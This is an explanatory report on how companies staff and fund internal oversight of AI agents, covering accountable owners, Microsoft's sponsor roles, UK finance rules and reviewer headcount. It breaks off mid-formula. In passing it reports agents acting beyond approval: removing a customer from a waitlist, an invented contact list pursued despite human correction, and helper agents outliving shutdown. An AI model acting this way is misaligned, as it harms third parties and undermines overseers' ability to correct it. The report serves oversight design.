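# How companies that run AI agents at scale staff, fund and keep internal oversight

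## What internal oversight of AI agents consists of

Internal oversight of AI agents is the work a company does to approve, watch, correct and stop the agents it runs. An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools and acting in other systems. For example, it might open a mailbox, look up a record, change a database entry or send money. The people who do this oversight and their rules, records and tools make up the company's oversight layer.

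A chatbot produces text and a person decides what to do with it, whereas an agent runs in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Gradient Institute for Australia's industry department, counts a system as an agent only if it repeats three steps: planning how to make progress on the task, acting with the tools available, and observing the outcome. The model does the planning, and surrounding software (the "harness") turns its output into actions and feeds the results back. A company can also build a pause for human approval into the harness.

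A chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until somebody acts on it, but an agent acts on its own mistakes. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, drew attention to an AI assistant that had booked gym classes for its user beyond the permitted timeframe and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved the removal, and the agent could not undo it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts an earlier case, in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine in 2025. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to employees who asked for them, and finished the month at a loss. A later version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, then lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's and gave away a games console. Models have improved a good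 deal since, so these losses are a poor guide to how today's agents would perform. But the gym case is recent and involves the same sort of failure, in which an agent works competently towards its goal by means nobody approved.

The organisation that puts an agent to work is its deployer, whether or not it built the underlying model. If a manufacturer rents an invoice agent from a software vendor, and the vendor runs it on a model from an AI laboratory, the manufacturer is the deployer. A laboratory whose own agents write its code is builder and deployer at once. The split matters because knowledge and responsibility can part company. The deployer knows what the agent is for and which systems it can reach, but may know little about how the model behaves, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen this gap. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, report that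 regulators want responsibility to rest with the deployer rather than the model vendor. The governance staff they interviewed answered that deployers struggle to keep a human eye on every agent. (Both authors work for Credo AI, which sells governance software.)

### One agent from proposal to retirement

A fictional manufacturer has six subsidiaries and receives about 9,000 supplier invoices a month. The head of accounts payable wants an agent to read each invoice, match it against the purchase order and the delivery note, and schedule the payment. She writes a short proposal that lists which systems the agent would touch, what it may never do (add a supplier, change a bank account) and how much a day of serious errors would cost. She names herself as the accountable owner, the person who answers for the agent's purpose, limits and results and can change or stop it.

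The proposal goes to a small oversight team in the risk department, which first assigns a risk tier, a class of agents that get the same amount of review because their mistakes would do about the same amount of harm. An agent that drafts meeting notes gets a checklist, while one that moves money gets tests and a senior signature. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's regulator for infocomm and media, lists factors to weigh, including the range of actions open to the agent, whether anyone can reverse them, and how much the agent decides without a person. Guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued with its international partners in May more directly recommends deploying in small steps and keeping agents to low-risk tasks. By that standard, an agent that pays bills should be deployed late, and the team decides that a clerk will release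 every payment by hand for the first six weeks.

The team also sends the proposal back once, because the agent was going to run under the owner's login, with access to everything she can access. This arrangement is common but bad. A healthcare governance specialist told Elsayed and Jones that a colleague without clearance for patient records could get at them by using an agent created by someone who had it. The team therefore gives the invoice agent its own account with narrower permissions. It tests the agent on last year's invoices, including known frauds, and the head of risk signs off.

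That signature is a review gate, a point at which an agent or one of its actions needs approval before proceeding. A second gate applies during daily work, when any payment above €10,000 needs a clerk's approval. IMDA also uses approval for payments above a preset amount to illustrate a setup in which the agent operates and a human approves only the critical steps.

Before the agent goes live, an analyst on the oversight team enters it in the agent register, the company's list of its agents with each one's owner, permissions, risk tier and status. The entry might look like this:

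| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Supplier invoice payment, six instances (one per subsidiary) |
| Accountable owner | Head of accounts payable |
| Permissions | Read invoices, orders and delivery notes; schedule payments up to €10,000 |
| Risk tier | High (moves money; hard to reverse) |
| Status | Active, payments released by hand until week six |

Nearly all of the ten people Elsayed and Jones interviewed agreed that such a list has to come first. The sample is small, and the researchers' employer sells tools for this kind of work, but the point barely depends on the survey, because a company cannot stop an agent it does not know about.

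Two clerks go through the held payments every morning, and the oversight analyst reads a sample of the logs once a week. Their hours count towards the company's oversight headcount, which is the number of full-time staff, or the equivalent in hours, that it assigns to overseeing agents. The reviewers' utilisation is the share of their available time that work already takes up. A clerk whose day is already full has no time for the extra work a bad day brings.

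In the fifth month, a large supplier moves to a new billing system, which reissues every open invoice under a new number. The agent checks for duplicates only by invoice number, so it misses them. The invoices match genuine orders and delivered goods, and overnight all six instances schedule and pay the same bills twice. They make 140 surplus payments, totalling about €280,000, each below the limit at which a clerk would have checked it. At ten past eight, a clerk in one subsidiary notices two identical amounts on a bank statement and halts the agent in all six subsidiaries at once. She can do this because the company has given her stop authority, the recognised right to halt an agent or a launch without first persuading the team that wants it. The treasury department asks the bank to recall the payments it can. Recovering the rest depends on the supplier's goodwill, because a company cannot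 by itself reverse a payment that another company has already received.

The owner has the duplicate check rewritten to compare order, date and amount. The changed agent counts as a new agent for oversight, so it goes back through the gate. The team reruns its tests with the 140 cases added, caps the total that all instances combined may pay in one night, and lowers the clerk's threshold to €3,000 for two months. The head of risk signs again and the analyst updates the register.

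Two years later the company replaces its finance system and the owner retires the agent. The IT department revokes the agent's account and keys and looks for helper agents it may have launched, because Reid and colleagues warn that these can keep running after the agent that started them is shut down. The analyst marks the entry "retired" and archives the logs. If the owner had changed jobs before then without a successor, an orphaned agent would have kept paying the invoices. An orphaned agent is one that still runs after its owner has left or moved, or that never had a named owner.

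Large companies call this division of labour the three lines. In this example, the first line is accounts payable, which wanted the agent, gains from it and owns the risk. The second is the oversight team, which challenges accounts payable, and the third is internal audit, which checks both. The second line is worth having only if it can offer effective challenge, meaning critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get something changed.

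### Setting rules, reviewing, and checking the review

Oversight covers three easily confused kinds of work: setting rules, reviewing, and checking the reviews. Setting rules includes deciding that payments above €10,000 wait for a clerk. It comes up a few times a year and requires judging what the company can bear to lose. Reviewing includes deciding whether to release a particular payment of €14,000 and whether the agent should run at all. This work grows with the number of agents and the volume of their actions. Checking the reviews means finding out whether the clerk who released the €14,000 really looked at it, and is the easiest of the three to skip because nothing visibly breaks without it.

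Reid and colleagues distinguish prevention controls, which keep a failure from arising; recovery controls, which catch it and limit the damage; and assurance activities, which test whether the other controls work. One assurance method they propose is to slip known errors into the stream of approvals and count how many the reviewers catch. Another is to have someone judge real past cases with ample time, then compare the verdicts with what reviewers catch under their normal load. IMDA also wants companies to audit human oversight regularly because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output and stop checking it.

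Suppose internal audit at the manufacturer plants twenty duplicates among the held payments and the clerks catch eleven. Before the test, the approval record looked perfect because every payment above the limit had a person's name against it. The company had a rule and a review process, but it didn't know that reviewers were missing nearly half of the duplicates. Reid and colleagues similarly point out that overloaded reviewers' scrutiny can decline long before any particular failure gets past them.

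The three kinds of work do not correspond exactly to the three lines. The oversight team both writes rules and reviews agents, and the clerks, who belong to the first line, review actions. A company can therefore have all three lines on its organisation chart but nobody testing the reviewers.

### Why agents strain older arrangements

Much of the internal oversight of AI agents consists of ordinary business controls. Reid and colleagues list the practices that carry over from managing people: giving each role only the permissions it needs, never letting one actor both initiate and approve a consequential step, keeping an audit trail, and vetting suppliers. They see no reason to reinvent these for agents.

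One difference between overseeing clerks and overseeing agents is speed. A clerk who misreads an invoice works slowly enough that a supervisor has days to notice. Agents run through the night, and a failure can spread through a system faster than anyone can step in. Escalation from clerk to supervisor to manager works only if the problem can wait, and with enough agents, supervisors and managers receive more cases than they can handle. IMDA concedes that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow "becomes impractical at scale". Reid and colleagues conclude that automated limits must handle low-risk, reversible actions, leaving people those that are irreversible, novel or costly. The nightly cap on the invoice agent is one such limit, and it would have worked even at three in the morning.

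The other large difference between AI agents and human staff is that agents can be copies of one another. The six agents that handled the reissued invoices were instances of one specification, and all failed identically. Six clerks in six subsidiaries would have handled the invoices in slightly different ways, and one would probably have rung the supplier. Reid and colleagues see no parallel to such identical failure in a workforce of people who think independently. Adding a second AI model as a checker helps less than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. The paper cites a test of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got an answer wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

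The usual ways of correcting staff also don't work reliably on agents. Dismissal does not deter an agent, which is one reason a person has to answer for it. Telling an agent that it is wrong may not be enough to correct it. Reid and colleagues describe an episode from AI Village, a public experiment with several companies' models, in which one agent invented a 93-person contact list and another created an empty file with a matching name. Four agents then searched for the list for four days while humans repeatedly told them it did not exist. The search ended when a person intervened. This happened in mid-2025, and newer models may take correction better, but a company would be unwise to rely on that when it could have a stop button.

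Approval gets harder as well. A conventional risk assessment lists everything a new system will do, and nobody can write that list for an agent with a broad remit. Reid and colleagues say many such agents never leave the trial stage because assessors will not approve behaviour they cannot describe. Companies usually respond by narrowing the agent's remit until the assessment can cover it, as the manufacturer did. Meanwhile, the number of agents that are never assessed is growing. Elsayed and Jones describe companies where staff without technical training have used simple building tools to create thousands of agents, a condition they call "agent sprawl".

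Some of the strain is still only predicted. When Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, marketplaces, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026, they found mostly internal productivity agents, whose output a person or a program could check, and narrowly confined customer-facing ones. They had yet to see a company deliberately connect agents across several business functions. Most failures caused by agents interacting may therefore be still to come. However, speed and copying can cause problems even when agents don't interact, as both did with the invoice agent.

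### How large the gap is

Two surveys from 2026 give a rough idea of how deployment compares with oversight. In January, Deloitte published a survey of 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries, all directly involved in their organisation's AI programme. Only 21% said their organisation had a mature governance model for agents, while 74% expected it to be using agents at least moderately by 2027. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's annual survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), reported in August that 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

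These surveys asked individuals about their employers and did not inspect the employers themselves. McKinsey's 40% is based on 595 people at large organisations, weighted by their countries' share of world output. It doesn't show how many agents each firm runs, so a firm with one busy agent in its IT department and a firm with four thousand could both be "scaling". The rise from 27% is more reliable than either figure alone, because McKinsey asked a similar sample much the same question both times. Deloitte's forecast for 2027 deserves some scepticism, because executives do not seem to be good at predicting what AI will do inside their own companies. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said that it had.

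The 21% is harder to interpret. The respondents help run the programmes they were grading, which should push the figure up. Deloitte, however, advises companies on agent oversight and benefits commercially from a large gap. Subtracting one survey's figure from the other's would not give the share of "ungoverned agents", because different people answered different questions months apart. Together, the surveys support only the modest conclusion that large companies are moving agents out of trials quickly and that most of the people close to the work do not claim that oversight is mature.

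Even the 21% with mature governance may have less oversight than the term suggests. Deloitte's examples of mature governance are clear boundaries on what agents may decide alone, real-time monitoring, and audit trails. A company could have all three and still rely on one tired analyst who has no authority to stop an agent and whose job is cut in the next budget. The manufacturer recovered because a clerk was at her desk at ten past eight with time to read a bank statement, and because someone had already told her that she could stop the agent. Arrangements like that depend on staffing, authority, money, and somebody remembering why they exist. How can a company give oversight enough staff for the agents it covers, the authority to stop them, and the means to continue after the people who designed it leave?

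## The accountable owner of an agent

The manufacturer's register lists the head of accounts payable as the accountable owner of the invoice agent. An analyst can fill in that field in seconds, even if the owner has never looked at the agent. Naming an owner is useful only if that person knows the agent, can change or stop it, has time to oversee it, and faces some consequence for neglecting it.

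### What an owner needs

An owner needs to know the agent's job, which is different from knowing how its model works. The head of accounts payable should be able to say which payments the agent may schedule, what it must never access or change, which past failures explain its limits, and how much the company could lose if it malfunctioned overnight. She wrote the proposal, so she already knows most of this. An auditor can test her knowledge by asking about these things without warning.

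An owner has authority over an agent if she can halt it without asking anyone, refuse a request to widen its permissions, and get an engineer to change it within days. If she can only open a ticket with the IT department, she lacks that authority and is only a contact person.

The time an owner needs for oversight is easy to overlook because most owners have another job, and little prompts them to check the agent until something has gone wrong. If the head of accounts payable skips her regular check, that should count against her at her annual review, as a missed budget would. But she should be penalized only for neglect, because an owner who expects punishment for any loss will be slow to report the next one. When the agent paid 140 invoices twice, the fair question was whether she had missed something she should have seen. Perhaps she had, since nobody in the company knows better than she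 does that suppliers sometimes renumber their invoices.

People often have only some of these qualifications. The developer who built an agent may know it best but lacks the authority to decide whether the company still needs it. The finance director could stop it immediately but may not have thought about it since the launch.

### One person, a team or a committee

A single owner is the easiest to find when something goes wrong, and she can't assume that someone else is reading the logs. But the agent still runs every night when she is on holiday or ill, and after she resigns.

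When a team owns an agent, members can cover for each other's absences, and several people know about the agent. But each member can leave the check to the others. This matters a good deal for an agent that moves money but hardly at all for one that drafts meeting notes, so making a department the owner may be the sensible choice for the note-drafting agent.

A committee can bring together a lawyer, a security engineer and somebody from finance, which suits decisions that a company makes rarely, such as whether agents may pay suppliers at all. It can't look after an agent from day to day if it meets once a month. The IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026) tells technology chiefs to stop assuming that "more reviews and committees alone" will let governance scale. IBM sells AI governance software, but Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards,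 which had no product to sell, reached a related conclusion about banks in 2013. It examined how banks had behaved before and after the financial crisis and found that senior bankers avoided personal responsibility for decisions because everyone had approved them.

IBM favours dividing ownership by subject. Platform teams own shared controls such as logging and rollback, risk and compliance staff set the thresholds, and business teams answer for the results of each use of AI. This is reasonable because no one person is expert in all of these areas, but it can leave it unclear who is accountable when every shared control works as designed and the company still loses money. For agents whose mistakes are expensive, it is better to make one named person accountable, with a deputy who can act in that person's absence. A committee can then decide which kinds of agent the company accepts.

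### Owner, sponsor and manager in Microsoft's directory

Microsoft has built a version of these roles into Entra Agent ID, the part of its corporate directory service that gives each agent its own account. Microsoft's "owner" is a technical administrator, and the role closest to the accountable owner is its "sponsor". Microsoft describes the roles roughly as follows, with a later correction to the sponsor's powers included.

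| Role | Who can hold it | Required? | Powers | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner (technical) | People or other software, but not groups | No | Change settings and credentials; disable, re-enable, restore or delete the agent | Only over the agents assigned to that owner |
| Sponsor (business) | People and some kinds of group | Yes, when someone creates the agent | Disable the agent or delete it recoverably; change its sponsors; request access for it | Cannot change settings, re-enable or restore |
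| Manager | One person | No | Request access for the agent's user account | Cannot modify or delete the agent |

Microsoft's documentation used to say that sponsors could enable agents as well as disable them. *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), a September entry in a public log of changes to that documentation, corrects this: sponsors can no longer count on being able to restart a disabled agent, and an owner or administrator has to do it. The restriction makes sense because a mistaken restart could do much more harm than a mistaken stop, which will often waste only a few hours. But the technical owner is optional and can be another piece of software, so an administrator may be the only person who can restart an agent. A sponsor who knows that may hesitate to stop an agent that the business depends on.

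Neither role has everything an accountable owner needs. A sponsor can say what the agent is for and can stop it, but has to ask a technical owner to change it. The technical owner may not know why the company wanted the agent. At the manufacturer, the head of accounts payable would be the sponsor, and she would need a technical owner who acts promptly on her requests.

Under this scheme, if an employee creates an agent without naming a sponsor, the directory makes that employee the sponsor. Administrators are exempt because, as Microsoft's *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities* explains, they would end up responsible for far too many agents. The sponsor assigned by default is often someone who was only experimenting. According to Simform, a consultancy that builds agents on Microsoft's platform, every new agent made in Microsoft's Copilot Studio since July 2026 has received a directory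 identity on creation. An abandoned draft can therefore have a sponsor who has forgotten that it exists.

Next, the agent needs access to company systems. The sponsor can request a package of permissions, which may have an expiry date. According to Microsoft, the sponsor receives a warning before that date and can ask for an extension, which may require a new round of approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses the access. This is the best feature of the scheme, because somebody will soon complain that the agent is locked out, but it works only where the company has set an expiry date.

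Regularly confirming that someone still wants an agent is a newer and less settled practice. In May, Microsoft staff told customers that companies could require sponsors or owners to review their agents periodically, but that these reviews were "handled manually" for now (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft has since documented preview policies that require periodic reconfirmation and a minimum number of sponsors, with a grace period before enforcement (*Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, in the same change log).

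That page also describes an optional policy for inactive agents. The directory notifies the owner after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. This removes abandoned drafts, but not orphaned agents that are still running, which are more dangerous. For example, an invoice agent that runs every night never becomes inactive, even after its owner has left.

### What happens when a sponsor leaves

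Microsoft's governance overview states that when an agent's sponsor leaves the company, sponsorship passes automatically to the sponsor's manager. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that without a workflow, the agents "silently transfer" and nobody alerts the manager.

Microsoft's instructions for administrators, however, list "Transfer agent identity sponsorships to manager" among the tasks that an administrator selects when building a "lifecycle workflow" in Entra. These workflows are sequences of tasks that run when an employee joins, moves or leaves. Other tasks on the list send e-mails to the manager and to any co-sponsors. *Lifecycle Workflow built-in tasks* includes the transfer for both movers and leavers. Microsoft's release notes present new templates for transferring sponsorship as a way to prevent orphaned agents. The template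 for a departing sponsor is available only to customers with a Microsoft Agent 365 licence, according to *Lifecycle Workflow Templates* (2026), a July entry in the change log.

The administrators' instructions deserve more weight than the overview because they describe the steps someone has to take rather than the intended result. If the directory automatically transferred sponsorship of every leaver's agents, a transfer task for leavers would be unnecessary. A company should therefore assume that sponsorship moves only where it has configured a workflow containing that task. Simform reached the same conclusion, and adds that the task needs a manager's name in the leaver's directory entry and that Microsoft documents no fallback if the field is blank.

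It remains somewhat unclear whether sponsorship transfers automatically, because Microsoft has repeated in several guides, including *Manage agent identities in your organization*, that it does. An administrator can find out in an afternoon by making a test account the sponsor of a test agent, putting the account through the normal leaving process, and checking who the sponsor is afterwards. Without a transfer, the agent is orphaned and keeps running with a former employee's name in the sponsor field, so a report that looks only for blank fields would miss it.

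Orphaned agents were common enough in 2025 for Microsoft to build a control for them. *Admins can manage ownerless Copilot agents with new lifecycle controls* (2025) announced a dashboard card, labelled "Missing an Owner", that lets administrators find agents whose creators have left the organisation. At first, administrators could only block or delete these agents, and only those made with either of two Microsoft tools. Microsoft planned to let them assign new owners two months later.

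Microsoft's IT department explains in *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance* that the company deletes an employee's personal agents when the employee leaves, as it would any other personal app. This means nobody has to take over an agent that only the departing employee understood. But Microsoft lets staff share some agents from a personal workspace with up to ten people, so colleagues can lose an agent they rely on. A sensible version of the rule would warn those users first and let one of them adopt the agent by accepting the duties that come with it.

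Microsoft keeps agents that belong to a team, provided that the people responsible attest that each agent still meets the rules and that there is separate confirmation of who is accountable for it. Professionally built agents also go into a central catalogue, and the IT department expects each one to comply with policy within 14 days of registration. That would be a long time for an agent that pays bills, since the manufacturer's duplicate payments took one night, but Microsoft also reviews riskier agents before wide release. In its experience, agents tend to fall out of compliance when the company introduces new policies, metrics or deadlines, so the owner's work continues well after launch, even for an agent that has not changed.

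All of this comes from Microsoft, which also sells the scheme and doesn't report how many of its own agents have an owner who really looks after them.

### Keeping the name and losing the knowledge

A transfer of ownership can go badly even when the workflow runs as it should and every field in the register is correct. Suppose the head of accounts payable resigns nine months after the launch, and her manager, the finance director, gets an e-mail saying that he now sponsors the invoice agent.

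In December the treasury department complains that the nightly cap on payments is holding up year-end invoices, and asks the finance director to remove it. His predecessor had the cap put in after the duplicate payments, and knew that the rewritten duplicate check had never handled a supplier that splits one order over several bills. The current director doesn't know either of these things. The request looks harmless and treasury is in a hurry, so he agrees. He is the right person to make the decision and has full authority to do so, but it removes the company's main protection against losing a lot of money in one night.

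Microsoft's guidance on workflows recognises part of this problem. It describes a transfer without notification as "orphaned accountability", because the agent keeps running while its new sponsor doesn't know they are responsible for it. Notifying the sponsor fixes that, but it doesn't explain why the cap exists.

When an agent's owner leaves, her manager is easy for software to identify as the replacement and has enough rank to act, but is usually further from the work than she was. A colleague who shared the work would often be a better choice. The manager is best treated as a temporary owner, with perhaps thirty days to name someone closer to the work and a rule that the agent pauses if he doesn't. The outgoing owner should leave a short note that gives the reason for each limit on the agent, the past incidents, the weaknesses she knew about and the changes she was considering, and should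 spend an hour going through it with her successor. This handover helps much less when a whole team leaves at once than when one person does.

### How many agents one owner can carry

Suppose an owner spends an hour per quarter on each agent, reading a sample of its logs, checking that its permissions still fit its job, reviewing any incidents and confirming who would take over as owner. A full-time employee works roughly 480 hours in a quarter (twelve weeks of forty hours).

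| Agents per owner | Hours per quarter | Time per working week | Share of a full-time job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 25 minutes | 1% |
| 50 | 50 | about 4 hours | 10% |
| 500 | 500 | about 42 hours | 104% |

An owner can oversee five agents alongside another job. Fifty take half a day a week, which she can manage if her employer removes that much other work. Five hundred are more than a full-time job even when nothing goes wrong, so an owner who also has another job would be signing for agents she has not looked at.

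The hour is an average, and an agent that moves money needs more. Copies of the same agent need less time each because most of the oversight work is shared, so the owner of the invoice agent doesn't need six hours for its six instances. An owner who couldn't manage five hundred different agents may be able to manage five hundred copies of one.

Owners also have to deal with incidents. IBM's respondents reported an average of 54 agent incidents in the past year that needed human correction, and expected their companies to run an average of 1,661 agents by 2027, 38% more than at the time of the survey. That implies about 1,200 agents at the time of the survey, or between four and five incidents a year per hundred agents. At that rate, an owner of five agents would deal with one incident every four or five years, and an owner of fifty with about two a year. An owner of five hundred, who already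 has no time to spare for even one incident, would deal with about 22 a year. The estimate is rough, because it combines two self-reported averages and leaves out incidents nobody noticed.

Automatic transfer can put a manager in this position without anyone deciding it. Suppose a manager has ten staff who each sponsor twenty agents. If two leave every year and he never reassigns the agents he inherits, after two years he holds eighty agents and should spend eighty hours a quarter on them, or two working weeks. His own staff may still be looking after their agents quite well.

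### How often ownership is hollow

No survey directly measures how many named owners can do the job. The nearest evidence comes from technology chiefs who are accountable for systems and from employees who need to find the person accountable for one.

IBM and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives between January and April 2026, at companies with average revenue of $14.4 billion. Two-thirds of the chief information officers and chief technology officers said they were accountable for systems they did not fully control. Among all respondents, 70% reported that teams across the business were deploying technology faster than IT could track, and only 11% felt completely prepared for the number of agents they expected within a year. In a subsample of 130 from the UK and Ireland, IBM (2026) reported similar figures of 62% for accountability without full control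 and 13% for readiness.

These figures are easy to over-read. The 70% refers to technology in general, including ordinary software that a sales team bought for itself. "Full control" is a high standard, since no technology chief fully controls a cloud provider, and "completely prepared" leaves out everyone who feels fairly well prepared. IBM's customers and prospects also have reasons to complain about lack of control, and IBM has products to offer them. Still, the two-thirds figure describes the most important problem here, responsibility without matching power, as reported by people near the top. Someone who built an agent in an afternoon and became its sponsor by default probably has less control.

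IBM recommends that no agent go live unless it is registered, owned, observable and stoppable. In its press release, IBM (2026) reports 25% fewer incidents at companies that build control into their systems. However, the analysis behind such comparisons combines ownership with six other features, including access controls, monitoring and rollback, so it doesn't show whether ownership alone would reduce harm. IBM also cautions that its findings are associations and do not prove a cause.

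The software company Asana surveyed 2,025 office workers in the US and the UK in 2025. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* reports that a third of them did not know whom to contact when a problem with AI arose. Asana sells software for organising work, so it benefits from findings that work is disorganised. The question was also about AI in general, so many of these workers may have been thinking of a chatbot that gave a wrong answer rather than an agent. The survey predates much of the recent growth in agents, and the figure may have changed since.

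The University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School found that a third of enterprises have no individual role accountable for AI. ITPro treats this as support for Asana's finding, but the two are less closely related than their matching fractions suggest. A company can have a chief AI officer whom its employees have never heard of. It can also manage without one by showing the name and phone number of each agent's owner on the screen, which is more useful to an employee who sees an agent misbehave.

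### Named ownership in British finance

The United Kingdom has the most developed legal version of named ownership, although it wrote the rules for finance, not AI. The Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority run the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which grew out of the banking commission's 2013 complaint about collective decisions. The regime began with banks in March 2016 and covered most other financial firms by the end of 2019.

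A firm must get a regulator's approval before someone takes one of the listed top posts, such as chief executive or head of risk. The application includes a statement of responsibilities, which lists what the person answers for. Banks and other large firms must also keep a map of how these responsibilities fit together, so that a gap between two managers is visible before it causes harm.

If the firm then breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can act against the manager personally. It has to prove that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position to prevent or end the breach. What counts as reasonable depends on what the manager knew or should have known, how carefully he or she delegated, and how much control the post carried. Parliament first passed a harsher version that would have made managers prove their innocence, but repealed it before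 it took effect.

The handover rules are the part most worth copying. Banks and larger firms must take all reasonable steps to give an incoming senior manager the information they could reasonably expect to need, including what is known about unresolved problems. Under the Financial Conduct Authority's guidance, the handover should include judgement and opinion as well as facts, and a view of what the successor should tackle first. The finance director would have learned why the nightly cap existed from a note like this, but not from an e-mail about a change of sponsor.

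The evidence that the regime works is favourable but weak. When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated it in 2020, about 95% of the firms that replied thought it had improved how individuals behaved. But the firms were answering their own regulator, and the many other banking reforms introduced in the same years may have contributed to any improvement. Penalties against senior managers have been rare, which could mean that the threat of them deters misconduct or that cases are hard to prove.

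One of the few penalties is closely relevant to agents. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and the move went so badly that many lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. Although he had not written the software and a supplier was operating the platform, the regulator faulted him for failing to make sure that TSB had properly checked whether the supplier was ready. The owner of an agent that runs on another company's model is in much the same position, because she can't inspect the model but can insist on tests before the agent pays anyone.

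The government is now loosening the regime. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed to remove the certification part, which covers less senior staff, from statute so that regulators could replace it with something lighter, and to reduce the number of posts that need prior approval. The two regulators also consulted on smaller changes, such as fewer updates to statements of responsibilities and more flexibility when a manager leaves suddenly. They aimed to settle these by mid-2026, so a company borrowing from the regime should work from the rulebook in force. The proposals kept the duty to take reasonable steps, but it is less clear how that duty applies to AI. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to explain by the end of the year what it expects of senior managers when AI causes harm.

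A company that deploys agents can write half a page of responsibilities for each high-risk agent, judge owners by whether they took reasonable steps, and require a proper handover when ownership changes, but it can't replicate an outside regulator who approves appointments and imposes fines. The regime also covers only a few senior people in each firm, whose salaries and staff match their duties, so it would be a mistake to extend its penalties to every employee who has built an agent.

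### The owner as scapegoat

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, compares the human in an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although an indicator in their control room showed only the signal sent to a valve, not the position of the valve itself, which had stuck open.

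A later case shows how hard it can be to distinguish neglect from scapegoating. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking away from the road, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. They also found that Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and had done too little to make sure its drivers paid attention. The driver was at fault, but she was also the last safeguard in a system she hadn't designed and couldn't change. Prosecutors brought no criminal charge against the company.

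Agent ownership can easily produce the same result. A payroll clerk builds an agent with a simple tool and becomes its sponsor by default. The vendor updates the model, the agent starts to misread one kind of contract, and forty people get the wrong pay. The clerk's name is in the register, although she had no say over the update and nobody told her about it.

The usual reply is that authority must match blame, and the British test of reasonable steps makes that principle more specific. For everything the clerk answers for, her employer should be able to point to something she could have done. If the company tells owners about model updates and lets them hold an agent back until it passes its tests again, it can fairly ask why she didn't hold hers back. Otherwise, whoever accepted the update on the company's behalf is responsible. An owner should also be able to refuse an agent or hand it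 back, and the agent should then stop until someone else accepts it. Nobody will accept some agents, and the company then has a good reason to retire them.

This answers most of the objection, but only if the company sets out the limits of the owner's control in writing before anything goes wrong. Afterwards, missed warnings look obvious, and the people who approved the agent, paid for it and hurried its launch all benefit if the clerk is found to have been careless. Internal audit is better placed than any of them to decide whether she was. Whatever it decides, naming her as owner does not change the company's own legal duties as a deployer.

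## How many people oversight takes

An owner can look after fifty agents in half a day a week because other people approve the agents' actions. At the manufacturer, two clerks spend time every morning approving the actions of a single agent. A company with hundreds of agents can roughly estimate how many approvers it needs with simple arithmetic, but it is much harder to estimate how many mistakes they will catch.

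### From workload to headcount

To estimate the daily oversight workload, a company multiplies four numbers for each risk tier: the number of agents, the actions each takes per day, the share of those actions that a person reviews, and the minutes per review. It then adds up the results for all tiers and includes the time for periodically re-approving the agents themselves, because their permissions and purposes change after launch.

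A reviewer's capacity is a good deal less than her working day. Meetings, e-mail, training and breaks leave perhaps five productive hours, and the company should plan to fill only part of those. The share it plans to fill is the target utilisation. The oversight headcount is then:

*people needed = daily workload in hours ÷ (productive hours per reviewer × target utilisation)*

A hypothetical company has 340 agents. Three hundred of them change records, and reviewers check 1% of the changes. The other 40 take high-stakes actions, such as paying suppliers, and a person reviews each action.

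| Work | Calculation | Hours per day |
|---|---|---|
| Record changes | 300 agents × 200 actions × 1% × 4 minutes | 40 |
| High-stakes actions | 40 agents × 50 actions × 100% × 3 minutes | 100 |
| Re-approval | All 340 agents | 20 |
| Total | | 160 |

If each reviewer has five productive hours a day and the company plans to fill 80% of them, each contributes four hours, so the company needs 40 people to cover 160 hours of daily review. The high-stakes agents take only about 3% of all actions but account for 100 of those hours. If those agents doubled their activity, the company would need 65 people. Reviewing every record change instead of 1% of them would require about 1,030 people, or three reviewers per agent. A company that can't hire that many has to review less, slow its agents down or automate some of the checks.

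All 40 people have to be at work on the same day. If each works 220 days a year, covering every weekday takes about 47 employees, and covering weekends as well takes about 66. The 20 hours of re-approval come to about 15 hours per agent per year. That is generous for an agent that updates delivery addresses, but may be too little for one that pays suppliers.

The least reliable input to a headcount estimate is usually the minutes per review. A manager who changes three minutes to one and a half in the spreadsheet cuts the headcount from 40 to 28, although the reviews are no easier. Timing a few hundred real reviews, including the difficult ones, would give a better figure.

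### Why reviewers need spare time

To a finance director, 80% utilisation may look like waste. At 95% the same company would need only 34 people, and at 100% only 32. But requests don't arrive at even intervals, and a reviewer with no spare time can never catch up after a busy spell. For a single reviewer, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time a request waits before its review begins:

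*mean wait = utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation) × mean review time*

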